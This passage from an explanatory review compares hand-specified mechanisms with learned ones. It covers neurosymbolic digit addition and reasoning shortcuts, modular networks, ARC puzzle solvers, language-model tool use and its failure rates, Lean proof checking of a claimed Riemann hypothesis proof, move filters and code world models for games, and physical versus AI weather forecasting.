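Both systems received the result of comparing every pair of numbers, which is much of the work of sorting. Dong and colleagues point out that swapping out-of-order pairs at random is then enough to sort the numbers. Since both systems had this help, the gap between them probably comes from the logical wiring, which treats all items alike, while the memory network received the comparisons as facts about numbered items. However, the perfect scores can only describe successful training runs. All ten runs succeeded at sorting, but only four did in the blocks world, and only two learned to identify maternal great-uncles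 in a family tree.

The other trial covers longer sums and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Neural-Symbolic Joint Training*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) built NToC, which has to learn the rules as well as the symbols. It starts with rules that allow every combination of symbols, then repeatedly removes combinations that almost no training example needs. They trained it on three-digit numbers and compared it with two purely learned networks, an LSTM and a DNC, and with DeepProbLog, which had the correct rules.

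| Sums entirely right | 5 digits | 10 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NToC | 91.2% | 82.9% | 68.6% |
| DeepProbLog | 89.7% | 80.9% | Timed out |
| DNC | 87.6% | 74.8% | 57.1% |
| LSTM | 81.6% | 61.1% | 35.1% |

Even a system with perfect rules gets fewer sums right as the numbers get longer, because it has to read every digit correctly, and two 20-digit numbers contain 40 digits. A system that misread 0.93% of digit images and made no other errors would get 91% of sums right with 5-digit numbers, 83% with 10-digit numbers and 69% with 20-digit numbers. NToC's scores are almost identical, so the rules it learned seem to work equally well at every length tested. Liu and colleagues also attribute most of its errors to misread digits.

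By the same calculation, the DNC makes errors at a steady rate of 1.3% to 1.4% per image, so it doesn't break down on longer sums either. This is probably because the researchers gave every system a large hint by feeding in one column at a time, starting with the ones, so no network had to discover that addition works column by column. The explicit rules can account for only the rest of NToC's advantage.

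On the Tower of Hanoi, the systems trained on five disks and then chose moves for seven or nine. DeepProbLog got 89.0% of the move sequences right with the correct rules, and NToC got 86.1% with rules it had learned. The LSTM got 79.3% and the DNC 66.7%. Here too the researchers supplied part of the answer, because they first trained the model to compare the sizes of two disks, and the best move depends only on how the top disks compare.

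DeepProbLog timed out on the 20-digit sums, even though it had the correct rules, because it calculates exact probabilities over all the possible readings of the images. A program that took only the most likely reading of each image could add the digits instantly. Marra and colleagues explain that systems can prepare for the probability calculation by compiling the rules into a circuit, but in the worst case the circuit's size grows exponentially.

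Other hybrids have done well on longer or recombined problems. *Deep Symbolic Learning* (2022) describes a system that learned to compute the parity of four handwritten bits. It learned the exclusive-or rule perfectly and got 98.7% right on sequences of 20 bits. In *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines* (2020), Chen, Liang and colleagues trained a network to write instructions for a simple hand-built processor. The combined system got every new command right in SCAN, the test of combining familiar commands. The processor already supported recursion, so the network didn't have to learn it.

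### Right sums from wrong digits

A network can learn the wrong symbols and still give the right answer to every training example. Suppose the training data contain handwritten 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s, but only in four combinations:

| Images | Correct sum | Intended reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 1 + 3 | 3 + 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 | 1 + 4 | 3 + 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 2 + 3 | 4 + 1 |
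| 2 and 4 | 6 | 2 + 4 | 4 + 2 |

In the last column, the network reads every 1 as 3, 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2. All the sums are right, so more examples of these four pairs would never expose the mistake. But given a 1 and a 2, the network reads them as 3 and 4 and answers 7.

Each training pair has one digit from {1, 2} and one from {3, 4}, so adding any number t to the labels in one group and subtracting it from those in the other leaves every sum unchanged. The labels are all still digits for five values of t, from −1 to 3, so five labellings fit the data, and only one is right. A single example of 1 + 2 = 3 would rule out the other four. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries of this kind and treats finding the labellings that fit as a constraint satisfaction problem, like a Sudoku.

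*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a *reasoning shortcut* as a set of learned symbols that fits the training answers as well as possible but doesn't have the intended meaning. In one example, a self-driving car must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights will make the right decision every time. If an engineer reuses the network in an ambulance and adds a rule allowing it to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might not stop for pedestrians.

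### How common shortcuts are

Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neurosymbolic system on all 100 possible pairs of digits and kept only runs that fit the data almost perfectly. DeepProbLog had learned a shortcut in 96.7% of these runs, Semantic Loss in 82.9%, and Logic Tensor Networks in all of them. Training on every pair didn't prevent shortcuts because each network processed the two images together and could, for example, read a 3 and a 5 as two 4s, which have the same sum.

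The rate fell to 0% when the researchers forced the systems to read each image separately and in the same way. Pairs of equal digits then determine the labels. For example, if two images of the same digit add up to 6, both must be labeled 3.

Reading the images separately wasn't enough when many pairs were missing. Another test used only 16 pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both false identifications and missed ones. DeepProbLog scored 85.1 on the sums but 0.1 on the digits, and Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.1 and 0.3, so a high score on the sums didn't show that a system had learned to read the digits.

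The same thing happened with real street scenes, where the task was to identify 21 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the road is clear, and use them to choose among four driving actions. DeepProbLog's rules prevent it from choosing inconsistent actions, such as both "stop" and "move forward". It scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the facts. A baseline without these rules, which learned the facts from labels and combined them with a simple learned layer, scored 70.8 and 62.1. The rules made the actions consistent but barely more accurate, and the facts DeepProbLog based them on were less reliable than the baseline's.

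### Remedies and what they cost

Marconato and colleagues tried several remedies on the 16-pair test. They labelled some of the digits, required the network to reconstruct each image from its reading, and encouraged it to use all ten digits equally often. No single remedy worked for all three systems. Combining all of them raised the digit score to 96.2 for DeepProbLog and 98.5 for Logic Tensor Networks, but only to 47.2 for Semantic Loss.

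Adding a second task worked better. In a separate experiment with a few pairs of digits, systems that learned only sums scored about 0 on the digits, while those that had to predict both the sum and the product scored at least 98. Together, a sum and a product determine two numbers except for their order. In the example above, reading 1 and 4 as 3 and 2 keeps the sum at 5 but changes the product from 4 to 6. A second task that uses the same symbols is easy to find for digits but may be hard to find for street scenes.

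On the street scenes, labelling the facts raised DeepProbLog's score on the facts from 39.4 to 60.5, but its score on the actions fell from 71.4 to 68.2. For many scenes, annotators had wrongly marked the facts needed to choose a left turn as absent, so every version of DeepProbLog learned to predict that they were absent.

Newer methods need far fewer labels. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), a network reads a new image by comparing it with labelled examples, which serve as prototypes. With one labelled example per symbol, DeepProbLog's digit score on the 16-pair test rose from 4% to 96%. On Kand-Logic, a test with patterns of coloured shapes, its symbol score rose from 25% to 94%.

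Labelling ten digits takes almost no effort, but relying on those labels weakens the original argument for the design, which was that the system could learn the digits from the rule and the sums alone. Marra and colleagues make a similar point about systems that learn their symbols from labels. With plenty of labels, an engineer could train an ordinary digit reader and add up its outputs with one line of code. Training through the rule is most useful when final answers are plentiful and labels for the symbols are scarce, but shortcuts are also hardest to rule out under those conditions.

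A small labelled sample is useful for testing even if it isn't used for training. The test should measure whether the symbols passed to the rules are correct, which *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (2024) calls *symbol correctness*.

### Modules and their layout

People can also specify how the parts of a network connect and let each part learn its own function. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, tested this with pictures of five scattered letters and digits and questions such as "Is there an A left of a B?" With 36 characters and four relations, there are 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, each first character appeared with only one second character during training, so training covered 144 questions and the test used the other 4,896.

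The researchers built networks from three trained modules. In a tree layout, one module handles the first character, another handles the second, and the third uses both outputs to judge the relation. In a chain layout, each module passes its output to the next. They compared both layouts with FiLM and MAC, two general-purpose networks for answering questions about images. Where the table gives two figures, each is for a different type of module.

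| System | Errors on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|
| Tree layout, fixed by hand | Almost none |
| Chain layout, fixed by hand | Barely better than guessing |
| MAC | 13.7% |
| FiLM | 34.7% |
| Learned layout, starting with a 50% chance of the tree | 1.6% and 0.8% |
| Learned layout, starting with a 10% chance of the tree | 31.9% and 47.5% |
| Tree layout, but modules learn which words to use | 27.2% |

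Dividing a network into modules isn't enough to make it reliable on unfamiliar inputs. The chain had the same kind of modules as the tree but did worse than the general-purpose networks, even though it learned the task easily when its training included every question.

The tree layout succeeded because the researchers knew that each question involved two characters and a relation, and built that form into the layout. The networks had only two possible layouts, and often ended up with the wrong one if it was more likely at the start. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that harder tasks have exponentially many possible layouts, so even a 10% chance of starting with the right one would be very lucky.

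More varied training data partly made up for knowledge that was not built into the networks. All versions of the training set had about a million examples, so only the variety changed. With two partners for each character, nine out of ten networks that had to learn which words to use got almost everything right. With 18 partners, MAC's error rate fell to 0.5%. A hand-specified layout is therefore most useful when the training data contain few of the combinations that the system will encounter in use.

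*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) studied how to assign inputs to modules in a neural network. Each input included a marker that selected a rule. For example, the numbers 1 and 2 give 3 if the marker selects addition and 2 if it selects multiplication. The networks had one module for each rule. The system did best when the researchers used the marker to assign inputs to modules, which amounts to a hand-written router. Networks that learned the assignment only slightly outperformed a single large network. In one case, a module was never active while another covered two rules. Correct assignment helped a lot when there were many rules but little when there were few.

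Other comparisons also suggest caution about crediting modules with improvements. *THEIA* (2026) presents a modular network for a logic in which statements can be true, false or unknown. A tuned ordinary transformer trained the same way also generalized to longer chains of reasoning, so the modules weren't necessary for this. In machine translation, *I Have an Attention Bridge to Sell You* (2024) found that an ordinary transformer usually matched or beat the best modular designs when given the same amount of computation.

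### Two ways to solve ARC puzzles

In each trial described so far, the same rule or layout applied to every problem, but each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now also called ARC-AGI) has its own rule. A puzzle usually has two to five examples of a coloured grid and its transformed version, and the solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. Nobody can write the rules in advance, but a network can generate a candidate rule for each puzzle.

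Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, compared writing a program to solve a puzzle with predicting the answer directly. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same 100,000 synthetic puzzles. One learned to write a Python program for the transformation (*induction*), and the other learned to produce the new grid without a program (*transduction*). With two tries per puzzle, the induction model solved 18.8% of 400 real puzzles and the transduction model solved 15.3%.

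Programs and direct prediction solved mostly different puzzles. The pattern persisted when the researchers retrained the models from different starting points, so it wasn't random variation. Programs did better on precise calculations and on puzzles that combine several concepts, while direct prediction did better on concepts that depend on a general visual impression. Rocha and colleagues argue that their exactness criterion predicts this division.

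The comparison is fairer than most because both models had the same architecture and training puzzles, but the program writer could try 2,048 programs per puzzle, while the direct predictor searched with only 20 candidates at a time. The synthetic puzzles also came with a library of hand-written Python functions for tasks such as finding objects and detecting symmetry. The training data also affects which approach scores higher. When a weaker model wrote the descriptions of the synthetic puzzles, the program writer solved only 11.1% and the direct predictor 13.5%.

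Larger efforts also benefited from combining the two. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's public contest, reports that the best entries using only one approach scored around 40% and that all the top entries used both. These scores came from models far weaker than today's, so they are useful for comparing the approaches but not for judging how well current AI solves such puzzles. Researchers have since moved on to a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, which is used in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026).

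Li and colleagues used a simple router to combine their two models. If a program reproduces every example in the puzzle, the system uses that program's answer; otherwise, it uses the direct prediction. This raised the share of puzzles solved to 26.5%. About 9% of the programs that fit all the examples still gave a wrong answer on the new grid. Roughly half of these errors were on puzzles where most of the fitting programs were right, so a majority vote would have corrected them.

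## Calculators, code interpreters and proof checkers in use

The ARC solver wrote a new program for each puzzle and ran it. Similarly, when a question needs a calculation, the language model in many AI assistants writes an expression or a short program. Ordinary software runs it, and the model uses the output in its reply. This is probably the most common way to replace a learned component with a specified mechanism, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

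### Four steps, one of them exact

When a learned model uses a tool, only the tool's execution is exact. The model still has to do the routing, by recognizing that it needs the tool, and handle both directions of the interface, by stating the problem in a form the tool accepts and using the result.

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) gave Codex, a code-writing model, a few worked examples. Codex then turned each word problem into a Python program, which an interpreter ran. On the GSM8K word problems, this method was 15 percentage points more accurate than PaLM-540B, a much larger model that reasoned in words.

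The interpreter can't tell whether a program fits the question. Take this problem: "A tank holds 240 litres. Each hour, a pump removes a quarter of the water that is left. How much remains after three hours?" A model might write:

```
water = 240
removed = water / 4
print(water - 3 * removed)
```

This program prints 60.0. The right answer is 240 × 0.75³ = 101.25, because the pump removes a quarter of the remaining water each hour, whereas the program subtracts a quarter of the full tank three times. Python ran the program correctly, so running it again would give the same result. Asking the model for a new program might expose the error, but only if the model interprets the question differently the second time.

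Execution has a scope too. Python adds whole numbers of any length exactly, but it rounds most decimals, so 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004.

### Arithmetic without the tool

In Mohsenvand's comparison, the strongest current models came close to a perfect score without a calculator, but they still failed on problems of some lengths. Each model had 20 problems at each length and up to 32,768 tokens to reason and answer.

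| Model | Sums of 10 to 100 digits | Sums of 300 digits | Sums of 1,000 digits | Products of 2 to 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60/60 | 18/20 | 19/20 | 120/120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60/60 | 19/20 | 17/20 | 120/120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60/60 | 18/20 | 9/20 | 120/120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59/60 | 18/20 | 2/20 | 120/120 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50/60 | 0/20 | 0/20 | 99/120 |

Most of Gemini's failures were easy to spot because it ran out of tokens before finishing. The wrong sums from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete answers with 1 to 637 wrong digits. Few people need to add 1,000-digit numbers, and for everyday sums a calculator now helps a strong model mainly by reducing computation, not by preventing errors.

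Small models that answer immediately often get multiplication wrong. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five of them on 16,991 multiplications, the hardest of which multiplied a three-digit number by a four-digit one. Accuracy ranged from 25.0% to 60.8%. One model, Qwen3.5-2B, gave wrong answers that were off by only 1.1% on average, and when it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time. A rough estimate would not catch an error like 47 × 83 = 3,921, where the right answer is 3,901.

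### How often the other steps fail

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measures the steps before and after a tool runs, using 1,000 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns an invented value that differs from what the model would probably recall, so the answer shows whether the model used the tool's value. The other 250 offer the same tools, but the model should answer without them. The table gives results for five of the 19 models.

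| Model | Used the tool properly | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Added invented data | Called a tool needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

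For most models, failing to call the tool was by far the most common failure. When Grok-4.3 called a tool, it used the result properly 98% of the time. In the accuracy formula, its r would be about 0.88 and its t about 0.98, so better routing would help it more than a better interface. The test predates the strongest models of late 2026. It also counts every ignored result as a failure, although in practice a model that doubts a surprising value will sometimes be right, because tools can break.

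Models can also call tools too often. In Soni's tests, every model except the two Llama models made needless calls on fewer than 2% of the direct questions. Other tests have found much more overuse. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), models averaged 0.93 calls on simple problems, nearly as many as on complex ones, and access to tools lowered Gemini 3's score on the simple problems by 11.49%. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) cites a benchmark where models did much better on questions that required a call than on those where the right choice was not to call. The rate of overuse evidently depends on the model and the kind of question.

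Soni's questions do little to test whether a model can state a problem correctly. Mohsenvand measured this separately on Qwen3.5-0.8B. Given four examples to follow, the model called the arithmetic sheet in 80.9% of the cases that needed it and wrote the correct calculation for 78.9% of word problems. Training raised these figures to 98.9% and 92.8%. Translating a word problem into a calculation remained a larger source of error than noticing when the sheet was needed.

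Learning to use the tool also made the model worse at reasoning over several steps, and exact arithmetic didn't make up for that. Bad calls were therefore only part of the reason for the trained model's lower score on new GSM8K problems. On the 619 problems where it used the sheet, it solved 327, while the untrained model solved 368 of the same problems without it. On the other 450, the trained model solved 198 and the untrained one 219. Adding instructions for the sheet to the prompt, without any training, lowered the untrained model's GSM8K accuracy by 34 to 37 percentage points. Extra instructions would probably lower a larger model's accuracy less.

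Many routing errors may be avoidable without a stronger model. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a simple linear classifier can detect from a model's internal state whether the model needs a tool, even when the model then makes the wrong choice. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) reports similar detectors for the model Qwen3. Before the model wrote anything, they ranked a needless or missing call above a sound decision 98% to 100% of the time. For calls with wrong inputs, the figure was 86% to 90%, and detection was possible only after the model had written the call. The Qwen3 paper also warns against reducing tool calls across the board, because the model then misses more of the calls it should make.

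It is less clear whether these failures become more common on unfamiliar requests, and that determines how far an exact tool extends a model's range. Soni didn't vary how familiar the questions were. There is some reason to expect trouble at the last step. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) notes that tool results look unlike most of a model's training text, and cites a finding that models become much less certain immediately after using a tool. A direct test would keep the calculation fixed, vary the wording from ordinary to strange, and count the errors at each step.

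### Checking an answer instead of producing it

A checker accepts or rejects an answer that the model has found by any means. Checkers are most useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. For example, Mohsenvand's system solves equations and checks each whole-number or fractional solution by substituting it into the equation. The check rejected all 200 wrong solutions that Mohsenvand planted. However, it covers only the solutions the system found, so it can't reveal missing ones.

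Checks that use less computation miss more errors. When the system expands a product, it compares the two sides at x = 1. For (x + 2)² = x² + 4x + 4, both sides equal 9. The wrong expansion x² + 5x + 4 gives 10 and fails, but x² + 5x + 3, which is also wrong, gives 9 and passes because its two errors cancel.

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics. In the proof checker Lean, the theorem and the proof are both written as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

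As Tegmark and Omohundro argued, people can trust a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, because a proof checker can verify it. A learned prover's mistakes only waste time. If a model's attempts at a theorem succeed once in 1,000 tries, 3,000 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of including at least one valid proof, and the checker's kernel rejects the invalid ones. On unfamiliar theorems, the model may never succeed. The system then returns nothing, which is usually much better than returning a wrong proof that looks right.

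### A proof nobody had read

On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper setting out the proof. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

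The code runs to 17 million lines, or about 340,000 pages at 50 lines a page, so no referee could have read it. Yet the next day the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, on four grounds:

- The formal statement is right. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it.
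- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several independent checkers in different programming languages.

Using several checkers guards against errors in Lean itself. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind of error that could let a false proof through. A false proof would now have to exploit a flaw in every checker to go undetected. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is consistent.

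### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean's guarantee covers the formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement means what they intended. If someone defines a prime as a number with no divisor between 2 and the number just below it, then 1 counts as prime, and "there is a prime smaller than 2" becomes a theorem with a valid proof. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven small Lean files to demonstrate such problems, including one that makes 1 a prime. Three files with misleading definitions or types passed every automated kernel check, and only reading the definitions revealed the problems.

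A sound proof can also prove a different theorem from the one a reader has in mind. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a count from Xena that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't include the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the chief result in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but someone who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the code proved the conjecture.

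Experts agree on the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, although no one has proved it. Outside mathematics, people rarely have such a statement to start from. If a hospital wants proof that an infusion pump never delivers too much of a drug, someone has to decide whether "too much" means the total over a day or the rate at any moment. A pump proved to stay within the daily total could still deliver that whole amount in a minute.

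### Blocking illegal outputs

Some rules restrict an output's form without checking whether it is correct. Software can force a model to answer in a fixed format by setting the probability of every token that would break the format to zero at each step. The answer then always has the right form, but if the format requires a date, it will contain one even when the source document doesn't.

Blocking tokens one at a time can also make answers worse. Suppose a model has to work out how many 16-seat minibuses 56 people need, and the format allows only whole numbers. Without this restriction, the model answers "4" 10% of the time and starts with "3" the other 90%, almost always continuing to "3.5". If the software blocks the decimal point, the answers that start with "3" end there, so 90% of the answers are "3", which is too few minibuses for eight of the people. If the software instead rejects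 each complete illegal answer and asks again, the "3.5" answers are discarded. Even if 1% of the answers that start with "3" stop there, about 92% of the accepted answers are "4". The second method is slower because it throws away whole answers.

In games, the rule can filter out illegal moves. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoHarness* that 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a Kaggle chess competition came from illegal moves. Their filter checks each move the model proposes and, if the move is illegal, prompts the model again with a warning. With the filter, the model's average score across 16 one-player games rose from 0.673 to 0.745, above the 0.707 of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 16 two-player games, Flash with the filter won 56.3% of its matches against Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%.

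### Filters that models write

Writing such filters by hand for every game takes a lot of work, so Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write them. The model drafts a function that checks whether a move is legal, then revises the code based on which moves the game rejects. This took 14.5 rounds on average. In new test runs, every move was legal in all 145 games, even though the researchers had removed the lists of available moves that some games display.

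That perfect score is the percentage of played moves that were legal, so it doesn't measure whether the filter also blocks legal moves. A chess filter that wrongly forbade castling would still score 100%.

For the one-player games, Lou and colleagues also had the model write programs that choose moves without a language model during play. These programs averaged 0.870, slightly above the 0.844 averaged by GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, though GPT-5.2 did better in five games and worse in only three. The programs cost almost nothing to run, while the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640.

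The same approach works beyond games. In *Self-Harness* (2026), agents rewrote the software that connects them to their tasks, and each change had to pass regression tests, which check that it hasn't broken anything. Success rates rose for all three models on all three sets of software and computer tasks, including on tasks the agents hadn't used to find the changes.

### Simulators that models write

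A model can also write all the rules of a game as code, which a standard planner can use to look ahead. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a game's written rules and records of five playthroughs. The model wrote Python functions for the legal moves, the effect of each move, the end of the game and the score, then revised them until they matched the records. Before each move, a planner called Monte Carlo tree search ran 1,000 simulations with this code and favoured moves that led to good results.

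This combination matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly in nine of ten games, including three of the four that the researchers invented. In games without hidden information, it played about as well as a planner given the true rules. The model couldn't write accurate code for gin rummy, which has intricate scoring. After 500 calls to the model, the code still predicted fewer than 80% of new transitions correctly. The system didn't lose to Gemini 2.5 Pro at gin rummy, but Lehrach and colleagues attribute this to Gemini playing the game very poorly.

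Code, like a trained network, can fit its training examples and still fail on new ones. In a bargaining game where the records never revealed the hidden information, the function for inferring that information passed all its training tests but only 67% of the tests on new games.

Rare rules are especially easy to miss. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) added a tiebreak to a small chess-like game that gives the win to the player with more pieces after 100 moves. This rule decides about 2.5% of randomly played games but roughly half of the games between competent players. A simulator without the rule can agree perfectly with a sample of random games, and its predictions were right in more than 98% of the positions its planner visited. But a player that planned without the rule scored 0.404 against an opponent that used it, counting a draw as half a win, compared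 with 0.495 when both players used it.

The expected harm from such an omission is

harm = (loss from the missing rule) × (1 − q)ᴺ

where q is the share of random games the rule decides and N is the number of games in the check. With q = 0.025 and 40 games, the check misses the rule about 36% of the time. With 200 games, it would miss it less than 1% of the time. If the rule decided only one random game in 1,000, though, 200 games would still miss it 82% of the time.

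In these tests, GPT-5.4 Mini translated rules that people had written but didn't discover new ones. It wrote 20 simulators from rules that left out the tiebreak. Nine passed the check, all from samples in which no game depended on the tiebreak, and all nine then played worse than a fair opponent. When the sample did include such a game, the simulator failed the check, but the model never worked out the missing rule. All 20 simulators it wrote from the complete rules passed and played almost evenly.

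The choice of games for the check matters more than their number. Aguilar Martín built another game and gave its simulator a faulty function for inferring hidden information. The function passed all 8,156 tests from 2,000 random games, but the player using it then lost every match. Replacing one of those random games with one played by a competent planner exposed the fault.

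## Weather forecasting with physical equations and with learned models

A short program can contain all the rules of a board game and simulate it exactly. The laws that govern the atmosphere are also well known, but no computer can solve their equations in full detail. Forecasters now use neural networks trained on past weather alongside models that solve the equations approximately. Both forecast the same storms and heatwaves, so researchers can compare a hand-specified mechanism with a learned one directly.

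### What a conventional model specifies

A conventional model divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates, in short steps, how the wind, pressure, temperature and humidity in each cell change. It uses Newton's laws of motion and the conservation of mass and energy. For air moving east at speed u and north at speed v, one of the equations is

rate of change of u = f·v − (1/ρ)·∂p/∂x + F

Here f accounts for the Earth's rotation at that latitude, ρ is the density of the air, and ∂p/∂x is how quickly the pressure p rises towards the east. If the pressure falls by 1 hectopascal (hPa) over 100 kilometres, the pressure term alone speeds up the air by about 3 metres per second in an hour. The part of the model that solves these equations is called the *dynamical core*.

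The last term, F, covers turbulence and other motion too small for the cells. HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, has cells about 9 kilometres wide, wider than many clouds. A cell's averages don't determine what happens inside it. If the humidity is 100% in one half and 60% in the other, the average is 80%, so a rule that forms cloud at 100% would produce none when applied to the average, even though half the cell is cloudy. Modellers therefore write approximate formulas for clouds and turbulence, called *parameterizations*, and tune their constants, so much of the model beyond the specified equations of motion is already approximate.

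### Fully learned models and a hybrid

FourCastNet, the model that Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) used in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, contains no equations of motion. It learns a single function:

weather in six hours = network(weather now)

The model represents the weather as 20 variables on a global grid with points 0.25° apart. It predicts six hours ahead and feeds each output back in as the next input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps. Its training data come from ERA5, a *reanalysis*, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physical model. Models of this kind run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional ones.

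In *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2024) presented NeuralGCM, a hybrid that keeps the equations of a written dynamical core but replaces the parameterizations with a network. The core calculates large-scale motion, and the network estimates the effect of everything else on each vertical column of air, using the same weights for every column. Kochkov and colleagues made the core differentiable, so training can trace how a change in the network's weights affects the whole forecast. According to *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends* (2025), the network learned from the difference between the core's output and ERA5 over forecasts of six hours to five days. It can therefore also learn to compensate for the core's errors on a coarse grid.

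NeuralGCM combines written physical equations with learned components. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) reports that, after training on satellite measurements of rain, the model forecast rainfall substantially better than the European Centre's set of physical forecasts, despite its coarser grid. But the equations alone didn't make the model stable. The researchers trained several versions from different random seeds and chose the most stable one.

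### The case for learning: hurricanes

Google DeepMind's fully learned model was the most accurate publicly available guide to storm tracks in the 2026 season through September 6, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry. It beat the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. On storm strength, it only matched the official forecasts, and the most accurate forecasts came from a blend of models that corrects for the models' known biases.

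These figures cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, but all the hurricanes in them were in the Pacific because the Atlantic had no hurricane until October 7 (WeatherNation, *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up*, 2026). When Hurricane Isaias reached Florida in October, the AI models "performed quite well for track", said Dan Brown, the center's operations chief (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026).

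Human forecasters blend several models, and in 2026 some of the blends they consulted included DeepMind's, so a learned model that beats the official forecast has not necessarily beaten the physical equations. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) compared the two more directly. On storms from 2023 and 2024, DeepMind's model had an average track error of 230 kilometres at five days, compared with 370 for the European Centre's physical ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. At three days, the learned model's wind speed forecasts were also 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, a physical model with a much finer grid, designed for hurricanes.

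The success on wind speed depended on the training data. Reanalyses understate the strength of cyclones because their grids are too coarse to capture the strongest winds, so Alet and colleagues also trained their model on records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, a related DeepMind model trained on gridded weather data. FGN predicted storm tracks better than the physical ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms compared from 2025, but its peak winds were too weak. The European Centre's AI model had a similar problem. Lowry called its strength forecasts "absolutely atrocious", though a simple correction cut the error to a third in its developers' test on 2025 storms.

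The learned forecasts can also be less steady. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's predicted track swung back and forth while the official one moved gradually east. The model still had the smaller track error overall. The center that issues the official forecast knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials have to use forecasts that change every few hours to decide on evacuations.

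### Storms stronger than any in training

Good track forecasts are weak evidence that a model can extrapolate because, as Sun and colleagues point out, a cyclone's path depends largely on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare. To test forecasts of strength, they retrained FourCastNet on versions of ERA5 without the strongest storms. They measured strength by the pressure at a storm's centre, which is lower in stronger storms, and removed every global snapshot with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5.

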